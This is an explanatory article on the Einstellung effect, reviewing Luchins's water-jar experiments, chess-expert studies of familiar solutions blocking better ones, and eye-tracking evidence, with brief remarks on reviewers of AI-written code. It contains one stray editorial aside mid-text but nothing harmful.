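# The Einstellung effect in problem solvers, chess experts and programmers who review AI agents' work

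## The water-jar experiments and what the Einstellung effect is

The Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps a problem solver from finding a better one or from seeing that the familiar one does not fit. The German word *Einstellung* means a setting or an attitude. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins named the effect and introduced its standard demonstration in his 1942 monograph *Mechanization in Problem Solving*, for which he asked people to measure out water with three jars. Psychologists have since produced the effect with mazes, hidden words and chess positions.

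The effect is now relevant to programmers who review code and plans from coding agents, AI systems that plan, write, run and change code over many steps with little human input. The code and plans often follow patterns that experienced programmers know well. If a familiar solution can hide a better one in a puzzle, familiar-looking code might hide a flaw from a reviewer. How far that inference holds depends a good deal on what the puzzle experiments established, and their findings are more complicated than the usual one-line summary.

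In a McGill University master's thesis, *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, Shulman (1951) traced the idea behind Luchins's experiments to unpublished experiments that Karl Zener and Karl Duncker ran in Berlin between 1925 and 1930. Zener and Duncker got people used to solving one type of problem in one way, then gave them a test problem with an obvious and simple solution. Most people overlooked it and used the practised method, while people without the practice tended to find the simple solution. Luchins adapted this design to arithmetic that anyone could do on paper and gave the problems to thousands of people of all ages.

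### Three jars and one formula

Each problem gives a person three unmarked jars (A, B and C), unlimited water and a target amount. In the first problem after a worked example, jar A holds 21 units, B holds 127 and C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100 units. The same formula, B − A − 2C, solves the next four problems. Luchins included these five "set problems" to build a mental set, meaning the readiness to apply a particular method.

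The next two problems look the same. One has jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18. The practised formula works, since 39 − 15 − 2 × 3 = 18, but so does filling jars A and C and combining their contents, since 15 + 3 = 18. Luchins called these critical problems; a plainer name is two-solution problems.

The next problem has jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The formula gives 76 − 28 − 2 × 3 = 42, while 28 − 3 gives 25 in one step. Only the second method works, so this is a one-solution problem. Luchins called it the extinction problem because he meant it to extinguish the habit. The series ends with two more two-solution problems, which test whether the habit returns. Participants had two and a half minutes for each problem.

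The full series after the worked example, as Sovansky and Ohlsson reprint it in *When High WMC Promotes Mental Set* (2016), runs as follows.

| Problem | A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | Shorter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | none |
| Set 2 | 14 | 163 | 25 | 99 | 99 | none |
| Set 3 | 18 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 5 | none |
| Set 4 | 9 | 42 | 6 | 21 | 21 | 9 + 2 × 6 |
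| Set 5 | 20 | 59 | 4 | 31 | 31 | none |
| Two-solution 1 | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 23 − 3 |
| Two-solution 2 | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | 15 + 3 |
| One-solution | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 (wrong) | 28 − 3 |
| Two-solution 3 | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 22 | 18 + 4 |
| Two-solution 4 | 14 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 14 − 8 |

The fourth set problem is a small flaw in the design, since it has an easier solution than the one Luchins was teaching. Abraham and Edith Luchins acknowledged this in *Einstellungs-Effekte* (1996) and added that the fifth problem also has another solution.

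Even if most people use the long formula on 15, 39 and 3, the reason might just be that 15 + 3 is hard to spot when there is a third jar. So Luchins needed a control group of people who start with the two-solution problems and never see the set problems. If they find the short method easily, the method's difficulty cannot explain why the others miss it.

Comparison with a control group does not show why practised people give the long answer to a two-solution problem. Someone who writes 39 − 15 − 6 may have failed to see 15 + 3, or may not have looked for it because the long answer is also correct. The one-solution problem helps separate these explanations. The formula gives 42 and the target is 25, so everyone who tries it has a reason to look for another method. People who had merely been content with the formula should find 28 − 3 about as easily as controls do. If practised people still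 fail where controls succeed, the practice has made the short method harder to find.

### What Luchins's students did

*Inflexibility of Experts*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, summarizes the water-jar results. Over 80% of participants missed the short method on the first two-solution problems and kept using the long one. Then 64% failed the one-solution problem, compared with only 5% of the control group.

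These figures do not all describe the same people, and the 64% is uncertain. In their 1996 report, Luchins and Luchins revisited the 1942 experiment and gave the results for 79 students at Brooklyn College. The students used the long formula in 82% of their answers to the first pair of two-solution problems, which matches the "over 80%", but 56% of them, not 64%, failed the one-solution problem. In these results, 64% is the percentage of long answers on the last pair of two-solution problems, after the one-solution problem should have broken the habit.

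Bilalić and colleagues credit their comparison with the control group to the Luchinses' 1959 book, *Rigidity of Behavior*. The book reports failure rates on the one-solution problem of 56% for 79 college students, 68% for 140 fifth-graders and 69% for 21 older adults. The pooled rate for all 240 people is 64%, which is probably where the figure comes from. If so, it describes a group made up mostly of fifth-graders. The better number for college students is 56%. Both rates are far above the control group's 5%.

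Some of the Brooklyn students who found the short method then went back to the long one. On the one-solution problem, 44% succeeded, but only 36% of the answers to the next two problems used the short method. Shulman quotes similar figures for another of Luchins's groups, college freshmen, who used the long method in 77% of their answers to the first pair of two-solution problems and over 60% of their answers to the last pair.

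Luchins interpreted all this as blindness. He thought habituation makes a person stop looking at the problem on its own merits, and he attributed this to the situation rather than to a general human rigidity. In the abstract of a 1950 paper, reprinted by the experiment-software company Psychology Software Tools, the Luchinses wrote that at some point "the habit masters the individual".

The effect was weaker in later students. For the 1996 report, Luchins and Luchins gave the same problems to 129 students at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the US Military Academy. Depending on the group, between 42% and 61% of answers to the first two-solution problems used the long formula, and between 6% and 22% of students failed the one-solution problem. Part of the drop might have come from students who never settled on the formula, so the Luchinses also looked at only the 54 who had used it on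 both of the last two set problems, as the 79 Brooklyn students had. Of these 54, 14% failed the one-solution problem, a quarter of the earlier rate.

The Luchinses offered several explanations. More of the newer students were studying mathematics or engineering, schools had given up much of their drill, students trusted teachers' methods less, and some students may have already known the puzzle because it was in so many textbooks by then. The Luchinses tested none of these explanations, but they did find that students gave more long answers at a computer terminal than on paper, and more on paper with 100 seconds per problem than with 150. However, each paper group had 18 people, and the students with the shorter limit were military cadets, so the groups may have differed in more than the time limit.

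The effect has not faded steadily over time. Sovansky and Ohlsson gave the original series on paper to 67 psychology undergraduates in Chicago, whom they sorted by working memory, the capacity to hold and handle information in mind for a few seconds. About a third of the low-capacity students and about two fifths of the high-capacity students failed the one-solution problem. The direction of Luchins's result has held up well, but its size varies a lot from one sample to the next, so the 64% is not a reliable estimate for another population, let alone another task.

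### How much practice, and what kind

Luchins claimed that the number of set problems made no difference once a person had solved one. He gave no systematic evidence for this, and nobody tested the claim on the jars for over sixty years. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, randomly assigned undergraduates to solve 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 set problems before the usual sequence of two-solution and one-solution problems. They dropped 16 people who had already heard of the puzzle, leaving 81. The percentages they report fit the group sizes in the second column of the table.

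| Set problems solved first | Students | Used the short method on both early two-solution problems | Solved the one-solution problem | Used the short method on both late two-solution problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 76% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 9 | 22% | 89% | 89% |
| 5 | 11 | 27% | 100% | 73% |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 20 | 16 | 12% | 75% | 38% |
| 40 | 14 | 7% | 43% | 29% |

Practice made students faster but less flexible. Those given a single set problem took about 32 seconds to solve it, while those given forty took about 18 seconds on the last one. Crooks and McNeil scored each student's flexibility from 0 to 5, with a point for each use of the short method, and the score fell roughly linearly as the number of set problems rose. They estimate that the odds of solving the one-solution problem fell by a factor of 1.10 with each additional set problem. Some theories of skill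 predict that flexibility returns once a method becomes automatic and frees the mind for other things. Crooks and McNeil found no sign of this up to forty problems, though they say it might happen after more.

They concluded that Luchins was wrong, which is fair for the score as a whole, but the results differ by measure. On the early two-solution problems, use of the short method fell from 76% to 22% after the first set problem, which accounts for nearly all of the decline, so Luchins was close to right on that measure. Failure on the one-solution problem was rare until students had solved twenty set problems, and became common only at forty. In this sample, one example was enough to make students prefer the long formula, but they became unable to find the alternative only after many more.

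The groups are small, and the 43% in the last row is six students out of fourteen. Students who solved forty problems had also worked for up to half an hour longer than those who solved none, so they may have been tired or bored. Crooks and McNeil doubt that this matters much, because the students were faster on the fortieth problem than on the first, but they grant that only a new experiment could rule it out.

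A mental set depends on what people learn from practice as well as how much they practice. One person who solves the five set problems may learn a recipe (biggest jar, minus the first, minus the last twice). Another may work each problem afresh by asking which pour would bring the level closer to the target. Winter and Ohlsson (2018), in *Strategy Specificity as a Predictor of Mental Set*, identified several such strategies among people doing the water-jar task. People who used specific, step-by-step recipes showed more mental set than those who used general rules of thumb. Winter and Ohlsson suggest that a recipe made for the problem at hand may be more accurate while the problems stay the same, but adapts badly when they change. This evidence is correlational, because people used whichever strategy they happened to adopt. An experiment that randomly assigned people to learn one strategy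 or the other would provide stronger evidence.

If the Einstellung effect comes from relying on a learned method, people with more working memory might be more prone to it, because they can keep track of longer methods. Beilock and DeCaro (2007), in *From Poor Performance to Success Under Stress*, found some support for this. When under little pressure, people with more working memory were more likely to solve multistep maths problems by laborious algorithms than by simple shortcuts. They were also more accurate.

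Sovansky and Ohlsson built a computer model of the same idea for the jars. The long formula has four steps: add B, subtract A, subtract C, subtract C again. The model first tries to replay the steps that solved an earlier problem. If that fails, it picks the pour that brings the water level closest to the target, and as a last resort it chooses jars more or less at random. With room for five remembered steps, the model used the long formula on the first two-solution problems 90% of the time, and changed to the short method after the one-solution problem had forced it to search. With room for only three steps, it could not store the formula, so it always found the short method on the two-solution problems.

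The people in their study fit the model only loosely. Across all 67, those with more working memory used the short method somewhat less often (a correlation of −0.28), but the difference between the high and low groups was not statistically significant. The model's low-memory version failed the fifth set problem in every run, while every student with low working memory solved it. People with low working memory can evidently remember the formula, perhaps as a single idea rather than four separate steps. The model shows that remembering a whole solution is enough to produce a set, but it is a weak account of who is prone to one.

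### Is it an error to keep using a method that works?

Shulman's objection that the jars were a poor test still deserves an answer. Someone who knows the formula can finish a two-solution problem in a few seconds. The short method saves almost no time, and looking for it would probably take longer than doing the sum. A person who writes 39 − 15 − 6 and moves on may therefore be managing their time well rather than being blind to the short method.

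Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*, turned this idea into a formal model. They reconstructed the data from Luchins's many conditions, which varied the number of problems, alternated problem types, added time pressure or told people to pay more attention. In their model, people begin with preferences formed by past experience and adjust them to get as much reward as they can in limited time. They report that the model explains all of the effects Luchins observed, including those psychologists had attributed to defective thinking. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* makes a related proposal about planning in general, that people appear rigid because they avoid the effort of representing a task's details and of switching from one representation to another.

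The findings on time pressure agree with this view. If people stay with a method because they lack the time to search for another, they should do so more when time is short, and Luchins found that they did. Shulman also cites a 1950 experiment in which the psychologist Milton Rokeach made people wait for different intervals between seeing a problem and writing the answer. The longer they had to think, the fewer rigid solutions they produced.

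For two-solution problems I think... 

[Strike the unfinished line above; the section continues here.]

This defence is sound for two-solution problems. It is weaker for the one-solution problem, where sticking with the formula saves no time because it gives the wrong amount. Someone using their time sensibly would drop it. Nearly every control found the solution, 28 − 3, but more than half of the Brooklyn students did not find it in two and a half minutes. They will have spent some of that time trying the formula, but hardly all of it.

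Other evidence suggests that people can look for an alternative and still be stuck. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a paper on attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder, describes recordings of people who thought aloud while they worked on the jar problems. They kept starting with the wrong jar even when they were searching for a new solution. Shulman also saw persistence when the shorter way clearly saved effort. He let ten rats learn a short path to food, then used a harness to make them take a long zigzag path some fifty times. After he removed the harness, they took the long path far more often than they had before the forced runs. Rats in a maze are only distantly comparable to people solving jar problems, but the rats' persistence can't be explained by the short path saving too little effort to matter.

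This answers only part of the objection. Binz and Schulz could reply that reusing old methods works well on average, even if it occasionally fails. That may well be true, but each failure still gives a wrong answer to someone who needed a right one. Crooks and McNeil's results also partly support the objection. After five set problems, most of their students used the long formula on the two-solution problems, but all eleven then solved the one-solution problem. For them the formula was a preference, which they dropped as soon as it stopped working.

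Definitions of the effect differ on this point. Crooks and McNeil define it as a tendency to go on using practised strategies after they stop being efficient or effective, which covers those eleven students. A conference talk, *The mechanism of the Einstellung (set) effect* (2022), defines it more narrowly as a well-known solution coming to mind at once and preventing a person from considering others. Only the narrow definition describes blindness, and a long answer to a two-solution problem is weak evidence of blindness. Bilalić and colleagues add that people rarely notice the effect in themselves, because the old method works and so gives them no reason to look further. Luchins tried to supply a reason by telling some participants "Don't be blind", and the experimenters in *Einstellung defused* tried to do so by giving theirs real jars at a sink.

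### Four biases that resemble it

**Functional fixedness** concerns the uses of an object or concept. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) recounts Duncker's candle problem, in which people struggle to see that a box of tacks could hold up a candle because they think of it only as a container. The Einstellung effect concerns a whole method, and a few minutes of practice can create it.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A person can show the Einstellung effect without holding any belief about the matter, although Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet present the effect as a pervasive source of cognitive bias in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*.

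Anchoring occurs when an initial value pulls a later estimate toward it, as when a high asking price raises a buyer's idea of what a house is worth. The anchor need not be familiar or a solution to anything.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without enough checking. Of the four, it is the easiest to mistake for the Einstellung effect when people review AI-written code. A reviewer might pass a flawed function because a machine that is usually right wrote it (automation bias), or because it looks like many sound functions the reviewer has read before (the Einstellung effect). An experimenter could tell these apart by attributing the same function to a human colleague, which should reduce automation bias but leave the Einstellung effect unchanged.

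## What a familiar solution costs a chess expert

Psychologists disagree about whether experts become more or less rigid after relying on their methods for years, rather than the few minutes that students in the water-jar experiments had known their formula. Chess suits the question because competitive players have ratings, so an experimenter can estimate how much a familiar solution reduces their playing strength.

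A player's Elo rating is calculated from results against other rated players. Under the standard formula, someone rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% over many games, counting a draw as half a win. With a 600-point lead, the expected score is about 97%. According to *Playing off the curve*, an analysis of German players' records, beginners usually start at around 800, experts are rated above 2000 and Grandmasters above 2500. Researchers usually assume an average of 1500.

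Bilalić and colleagues use finer ranks in *Inflexibility of Experts*, the main study of the effect in chess. Class C players have 1400 to 1600 points, Class B players 1600 to 1800 and Class A players 1800 to 2000. The higher ranks are Candidate Master (2000 to 2200), Master (2200 to 2400), International Master (2400 to 2500) and Grandmaster. The researchers count everyone from Candidate Master up as an expert.

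Several of the experiments use a pattern called the smothered mate. Checkmate, or mate, ends the game when a king is under attack and cannot escape. In a smothered mate the attacker is a knight, which can jump over other pieces, and the king cannot move because its own pieces occupy the squares around it. The attacking player usually sets this up by moving the queen, the strongest piece, right next to the king. The defender's rook has to capture the queen, which fills the king's last free square. Young players all learn this sequence, and it is hard to forget.

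### Saariluoma's two experiments

In 1990 the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma adapted Luchins's design to chess. As Bilalić and colleagues describe it, he gave twelve players four problems that could be solved with a smothered mate, then a position that contained a smothered mate and two shorter mates. Ten of the twelve missed both shorter mates. Half the players then practised one of the shorter mates, and the other half practised the other. When the players saw the original position again, each group used the mate it had just practised and missed the other.

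Saariluoma also compared two matched groups of six players. One group was given positions with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. Of the solutions they chose, 67% were the familiar one and 11% were the better one. For the other group, he moved one piece in each position so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and success with the better solution was 69%. He concluded that the familiar solution had been blocking the better one, which was not especially hard to find.

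Bilalić and colleagues criticise these experiments on three counts. Saariluoma did not give players who missed the better solution a one-solution problem, so he could not tell whether they knew the idea behind it. He told them to find a mate as fast as possible, which discouraged them from looking for a second one. The players were also fairly weak, with only three rated above 2100. The matched groups partly answer the first criticism, but with six players in each, one or two who knew the right pattern could change the result considerably.

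The two players who avoided the effect at first were a master and the only Grandmaster. This might have been chance, or the strongest players might be able to resist a familiar solution. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tried to find out which.

### A long mate that hides a short one

The first experiment tested 34 experts and left out the set problems, since strong players already know the smothered mate. In the two-solution position, White can force a smothered mate in five moves or a less familiar mate in three. Both start with the same queen check. White then either checks with the knight, which continues the smothered mate, or moves the queen without giving check and mates on the next turn. In the one-solution version, a black bishop stands on a different square and guards the square the knight needs, so only the three-move mate works.

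The experimenters asked for the shortest way to win, set no time limit and recorded the players thinking aloud. The smothered mate was therefore a wrong answer, although in a real game a mate in five wins just as surely as a mate in three. The recordings show that every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. The instruction gave them a reason to keep looking, which the students with the two-solution jar problems did not have.

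All six Grandmasters found the three-move mate, as did three of the six International Masters, two of the eleven Masters and none of the eleven Candidate Masters. The 23 players who missed it all found it later in the one-solution version, where the smothered mate was unavailable, so they had the skill to find it.

Bilalić and colleagues also showed the two-solution position to several players below Candidate Master, and all of them missed the short mate. The experts therefore did no worse than these weaker players. They did badly only compared with how they did once the smothered mate was gone.

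Stronger players were clearly more likely to find the short mate, but the experiment does not establish that Grandmasters are immune to the Einstellung effect. All six Grandmasters found the mate, a result statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. The experimenters' statistical model, fitted to all the experts, gives an average Grandmaster a 64% chance of finding it, an International Master 32%, a Master 12% and a Candidate Master 1%. In this model, the odds of success fall by a factor of 3.67 for every 100-point drop in rating.

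### Looking for the best move

The smothered mate is unusually memorable, and the two solutions differ only from White's second move onward, so players had to find the shorter one in a position they were imagining. For a second experiment, the researchers therefore chose five positions that were more ordinary, three from Saariluoma and two of their own, in which the two solutions start with different moves. In one, White can either win a rook for a knight with a knight check or sacrifice the queen and force mate two moves later. The researchers asked 36 other experts for "the best move" and allowed five minutes per position.

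On the four harder positions, International Masters and Grandmasters together found the best move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. Again, everyone who missed a best move found it in the one-solution version. The odds of success fell by a factor of 1.82 for each 100-point drop in rating, a smaller decline than with the smothered mate.

Some of these players never had to overcome the familiar move, because they saw the better one immediately. This happened in half the attempts by International Masters and Grandmasters, a quarter of those by Masters and 9% of those by Candidate Masters. The researchers therefore took the three positions where at least one player had seen the best move immediately, and counted only the attempts in which the player had not. International Masters and Grandmasters still found it in 11 of 12 such attempts, compared with 13 of 24 for Masters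 and 11 of 32 for Candidate Masters.

The fifth position was easier, and every expert found the best move in it. Fewer than half of the Class C players found it in the two-solution version, though all of them found it in the one-solution version. Whether the effect appears therefore depends on how hard the better solution is for the player to find.

In most of these positions, the familiar move was second best. But in the third, Bilalić and colleagues say it loses by force, and experts did worst on this position. A quarter of the International Masters and Grandmasters missed the best move, as did a third of the Masters and nearly all the Candidate Masters.

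### Reviving a plan after rejecting it

The third experiment tested whether players could return to a strategic plan that they had just been right to reject. The twelve participants specialized in one opening and knew its standard plans. In the first position, pushing a pawn to g5 is a good move for Black. In the second, a white bishop stands on a different square, which makes the push a mistake. All twelve players solved both positions.

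In the third position the bishop was still on the square that had ruled out the push, but a white knight had moved to a square where it could no longer help White defend, so the push was good again. Four of the five Grandmasters found it within the ten minutes allowed, but none of the four Masters or three Candidate Masters did.

Most players here mentioned the right plan but dismissed it, which is a different mistake from missing the three-move mate. They apparently rejected it because the bishop was still there, although that familiar objection no longer applied. The players who succeeded were also unhappy with the alternatives, so they went back and examined the plan more closely.

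This is the weakest of the three experiments. Nobody saw the third position without the other two, so there is no way to know how many Masters would have solved it otherwise. They may have failed because they had just rejected the plan, or because the position is very hard. The experiment used specialists to reduce differences in knowledge, but Bilalić and colleagues accept that the Grandmasters judged the position better, and that such judgement depends on knowledge.

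### Where "three standard deviations" comes from

The study's best-known result is that a familiar solution reduced experts to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and the researchers take it to be 200 Elo points. They worked out the loss by giving the one-solution problems, which lack the familiar solution, to 24 weaker players, eight from each class. They then compared these results with each expert group's results on problems that had a familiar solution, to find which class did about as well.

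| Experts, familiar solution available | Success | Weaker players, familiar solution removed | Success | Gap in average Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Smothered-mate position* | | | | |
| International Masters | 50% | Class A | 63% | 548 |
| Masters | 18% | Class B | 13% | 628 |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | Class C | 0% | 623 |
| *Four best-move positions* | | | | |
| International Masters and Grandmasters | 92% | Class A | 91% | 620 |
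| Masters | 69% | Class B | 66% | 624 |
| Candidate Masters | 35% | Class C | 47% | 610 |

The gaps average about 600 points, or three standard deviations of 200 points each. This is a very large loss, because a player rated 600 points below an opponent hardly ever wins.

The comparisons in the smothered-mate experiment are imprecise because the groups were small. Three successes out of six are compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 88%, and the 13% for Class B is one player out of eight. The match between Candidate Masters and Class C players is even less informative. Both groups scored zero, as beginners presumably would have, so the match shows that the loss was large but not how large.

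A rough check that uses more of the data gives a similar answer. According to the researchers' model, a player needs a rating of about 2500 to have an even chance of finding the three-move mate when the smothered mate is also available. Without the smothered mate, the success rate rises from 13% among Class B players (average rating 1677) to 63% among Class A players (average rating 1895). Linear interpolation between those points gives an even chance at a rating of about 1840. The difference is about 660 points, or slightly over three standard deviations.

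The best-move experiment gave a similar figure with different positions and experts. This supports the estimate, but the two results are not fully independent because both experiments compared the experts with the same 24 weaker players. If those players were unusually good or bad for their ratings, both estimates would be off in the same direction.

The estimate depends more on the choice of positions than on the size of the groups. In the position where the familiar move loses, each group of experts did worse than the class three standard deviations below it. Masters, for example, scored 67% and Class B players 88%. In the fourth position each group did better than its matching class, with 75% for Masters and 50% for Class B. In the easy fifth position the experts' performance did not measurably drop. The researchers left that position out of the comparison because everyone in both groups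 solved the version they were matched on. That is reasonable, but it means the estimate describes positions hard enough to show an effect, rather than the average effect of having a familiar solution in mind, even in chess.

The standard deviation used here is also a convention. Bilalić and colleagues repeat the estimate in their 2010 review, again assuming an average rating of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* likewise describes an average rating of 2405 as 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. Actual groups of players can be more spread out. The 392 rated players in *The Effect of COVID-19 Confinement in Behavioral, Psychological, and Training Patterns* had an average rating of 1885 and a standard deviation of 349, which would make 600 points only 1.7 standard deviations instead of three. They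 were survey respondents and may not represent chess players in general. Still, "about 600 Elo points, on difficult positions" is a safer way to state the result, since it does not depend on how widely ratings vary across the whole population.

### A few seconds of searching

After noticing the smothered mate, the Grandmasters took a median of 7 seconds to find the shorter mate. The International Masters and Masters who found it took 9 and 10 seconds. Those who didn't find it gave up after about as long, 9 seconds for International Masters and 8 for both Masters and Candidate Masters. The pattern was the same in the best-move experiment, where medians were between 9 and 22 seconds and successful players did not search significantly longer than others of the same rank.

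Bilalić and colleagues infer that the players who failed were not less motivated. That seems right, but weaker players need longer to find the solution, so the same amount of time gives them a lower chance of success. When the smothered mate was removed from the position, International Masters took 23 seconds on average to find the short mate, Masters 44 and Candidate Masters 120. A Candidate Master who stopped after 8 seconds had searched for far less time than he would normally have needed.

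The 120 seconds may overstate how long the search takes, because these players had just worked on the two-solution version. In a later experiment, experts who started with the one-solution problem took 37 seconds, while those who had seen the two-solution problem first took 78. But even 37 seconds is more than four times as long as most of the unsuccessful players spent looking.

The smothered mate may have interfered with the players' search, and it also gave them an acceptable answer that let them stop. Recordings of players' eye movements are evidence for the interference. The time figures suggest that stopping early mattered too, especially for the Candidate Masters. An experiment that made players keep looking for two more minutes could show how much of the loss comes from each.

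Medvegy and colleagues (2022), whose study Raab set out to replicate, found that chess experts generally consider only a few moves and often pick the first one they think of. This usually works well for them. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) tested 63 players from Candidate Master to world class and found that stronger players judged positions more accurately even when they saw them for only eight seconds.

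### Other experts did not see it coming

The researchers showed both solutions of the smothered-mate position to twelve other experts, with an average rating of 2231, and asked them to predict how many players of each rank would find the shorter one. The experts also made predictions for the four harder best-move positions.

| Players | Predicted, smothered mate | Actual | Predicted, best move | Actual |
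|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 86% | 50% | 97% (with Grandmasters) | 92% |
| Masters | 74% | 18% | 89% | 69% |
| Candidate Masters | 59% | 0% | 73% | 35% |

One of the twelve objected that "No Master would miss" the shorter mate. Nine of the eleven Masters had missed it.

Bilalić and colleagues take this as a sign that experts underestimate the Einstellung effect. They probably do, but by less than the comparison suggests, because the twelve had already seen the answer, and almost any puzzle looks easier once you know the solution. They might also have overestimated how many Class B players would solve the one-solution version, where no familiar solution gets in the way. Asking them for that estimate would have shown how much of their error came from hindsight rather than from underestimating the effect.

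Players who had just made the mistake themselves were just as surprised. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes five experts who missed the short mate in the same position during the eye-movement study, then found it easily in the one-solution version. When the researchers told them the mate had been there the first time, one replied, "No, it is impossible", and insisted that the position must have been different.

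### How well the results hold up

The eye-movement study repeated the basic result with new players, but it came from the same research group and used the same position. Sheridan and Reingold (2013) ran a more independent test in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, giving new positions to 17 experts, with an average Canadian rating of 2223, and 17 unrated club players, whom they call novices. In each position, a familiar mate seemed available in one corner of the board, but one of Black's pieces prevented it.

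In one of the four positions, the familiar-looking move was still good, although a knight move elsewhere was better. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose the familiar move. This supports the claim that a good familiar move can keep strong players from a better one. The equal counts are only weak evidence against the skill gradient, because the choice of one particular move is a crude measure. A novice who avoids the familiar move may play something worse, and across all four positions the experts chose much better moves.

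Sheridan and Reingold's experiment cannot confirm the loss of 600 points, because they did not remove the familiar move from this position to see who would then find the better one. Some players who chose the familiar move had misjudged it as well as missing the better one. In interviews afterwards, two of the eight experts and four of the eight novices had not ruled out that it led to mate.

In the other three positions the familiar move was a blunder, and all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players look elsewhere when they see that the familiar move leads to a bad outcome, a prompt they don't get when the move is good. This explanation is somewhat uncertain because everyone saw the position with the good familiar move first and may have grown more suspicious by the time they reached the other three.

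Their result also seems to conflict with one from the 2008 study, in which many experts missed the best move even though the familiar move lost by force. The most likely explanation is that players avoid being misled by a bad familiar move only if they notice that it is bad. Sheridan and Reingold's experts generally saw that Black could defend. If the refutation is harder to see, a losing move can look just as satisfactory as a good one. Neither experiment varied how easy the refutation was to see, so this explanation is a guess.

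The skill gradient was also found in only a handful of chosen positions, and it may not apply to every position a strong player meets. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) compared how often players of different ratings blundered in the same frequently occurring positions. In some of them, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples it gives, the player to move had a forced win, so giving it up could not have been a clever long-term gamble. The study does not trace these errors to familiar solutions, and they may have other causes.

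## Where chess players look when a familiar solution holds them

The chess players who missed the three-move mate all said they had looked for a shorter solution than the smothered mate. It was unclear from their reports whether they had searched the board properly and failed, or had kept thinking about the smothered mate while believing they were searching. To find out, Bilalić and colleagues gave the problem to new players and recorded where they looked.

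### What an eye tracker records

When people look at a chessboard, their eyes jump from place to place. Brams et al. (2019), in a review of research on expert performance, call these rapid jumps saccades and the periods of steady gaze between them fixations. An eye tracker films the eye, usually in infrared light, and converts its position into a point on the screen. The tracker in Sheridan and Reingold's chess experiment took 1,000 readings a second, with an error of less than half a degree of visual angle. Each square of the board was about 3.4 degrees wide, so the researchers could tell which square a player was looking at. Researchers can add up the time a player spends looking at certain squares, or count visits to a region. A visit, which Sheridan and Reingold call a dwell, is one or more fixations in the region before the eyes leave it.

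Eye movements are only indirect evidence of thought. A player can look at one square while weighing several moves that involve it, or look at one piece while planning to move another. Strong players also take in much that they don't look at directly. Summarizing earlier research, de Winter et al. write that experts find the best move by looking at crucial pieces, or at empty squares between them, rather than at individual pieces. An expert looking at an empty square may therefore be considering everything around it.

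Looking time is still informative, because experts quickly look at what matters. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an experiment in which two groups of players, with average ratings of 2238 and 1786, chose the best move in a series of positions. The stronger group made a larger share of their eye fixations on pieces relevant to the best move, and the difference appeared within the first five fixations. So an expert who spends very little time looking at the squares that a solution needs is probably not working on that solution.

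### Searching for a new mate while looking at the old one

The eye-tracking study, published in 2008, used only Candidate Masters. One group saw the two-solution version of the smothered-mate position, and none found the shorter mate. Everyone in another group, which saw the one-solution version, found it. Bilalić and McLeod mention only five players in their account of the experiment.

The researchers chose three squares they considered crucial only to the smothered mate and four they considered crucial only to the shorter one. They measured the percentage of time players spent looking at each set during the first ten seconds, the last five seconds before the answer, and four equal periods in between.

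Everyone in the two-solution group noticed the smothered mate and said they then looked for a shorter one. Throughout that search, they looked mostly at the squares of the smothered mate and spent little time on those of the shorter mate. Players in the one-solution group first looked about equally at both sets of squares, then turned to those of the shorter mate shortly before announcing it.

The last few seconds are the weakest part of this evidence, because players who have found a mate naturally look at the squares it uses, and players about to answer with the smothered mate may run through it once more. The earlier periods are stronger evidence because neither group had found the shorter mate yet, but only the one-solution group was paying much attention to the shorter mate's squares.

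Some squares assigned to one solution also matter in the other. White's knight starts on g5, one of the smothered-mate squares, and from there it guards h7, where the queen gives mate in one line of the shorter solution. The researchers assigned h6 to the shorter mate, but the knight also gives check there halfway through the smothered mate. A player looking at either square could therefore be considering either solution. This probably does not explain the difference between the groups, since the researchers used the same squares for both groups, but it makes the exact percentages less meaningful.

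The recordings show that players spent little time on some squares, but not that they never looked at them. They therefore don't fully support the claim in Bilalić and McLeod's popular article that people under the influence of the effect are "literally blind to certain details". Two squares of the shorter mate, g7 and h7, touch g8, one of the squares of the smothered mate, so a player looking at g8 would have had them close to the centre of vision. The players could probably see all the relevant squares well enough, but they seem not to have thought of using them in a different way.

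The smothered mate slowed players down even after it had stopped working. Players who had already met the two-solution position took about twice as long over the almost identical one-solution version as a comparable group that started with it (78 seconds against 37). Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the familiar solution went on distracting them. Alternatively, these players may have convinced themselves that there was no shorter mate, or spent time working out what had changed. The delay shows that the first problem made the second harder, but it does not show on its own that the players' attention was still on the old solution.

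The sources differ on which group the 37-second average describes. Bilalić and McLeod give it as the average time before the tracked players settled on the smothered mate in the two-solution position. Both groups could have averaged 37 seconds, but the popular article may have attached the number to the wrong group. The researchers' 2010 review is the safer source because it compares the two groups and explains the comparison.

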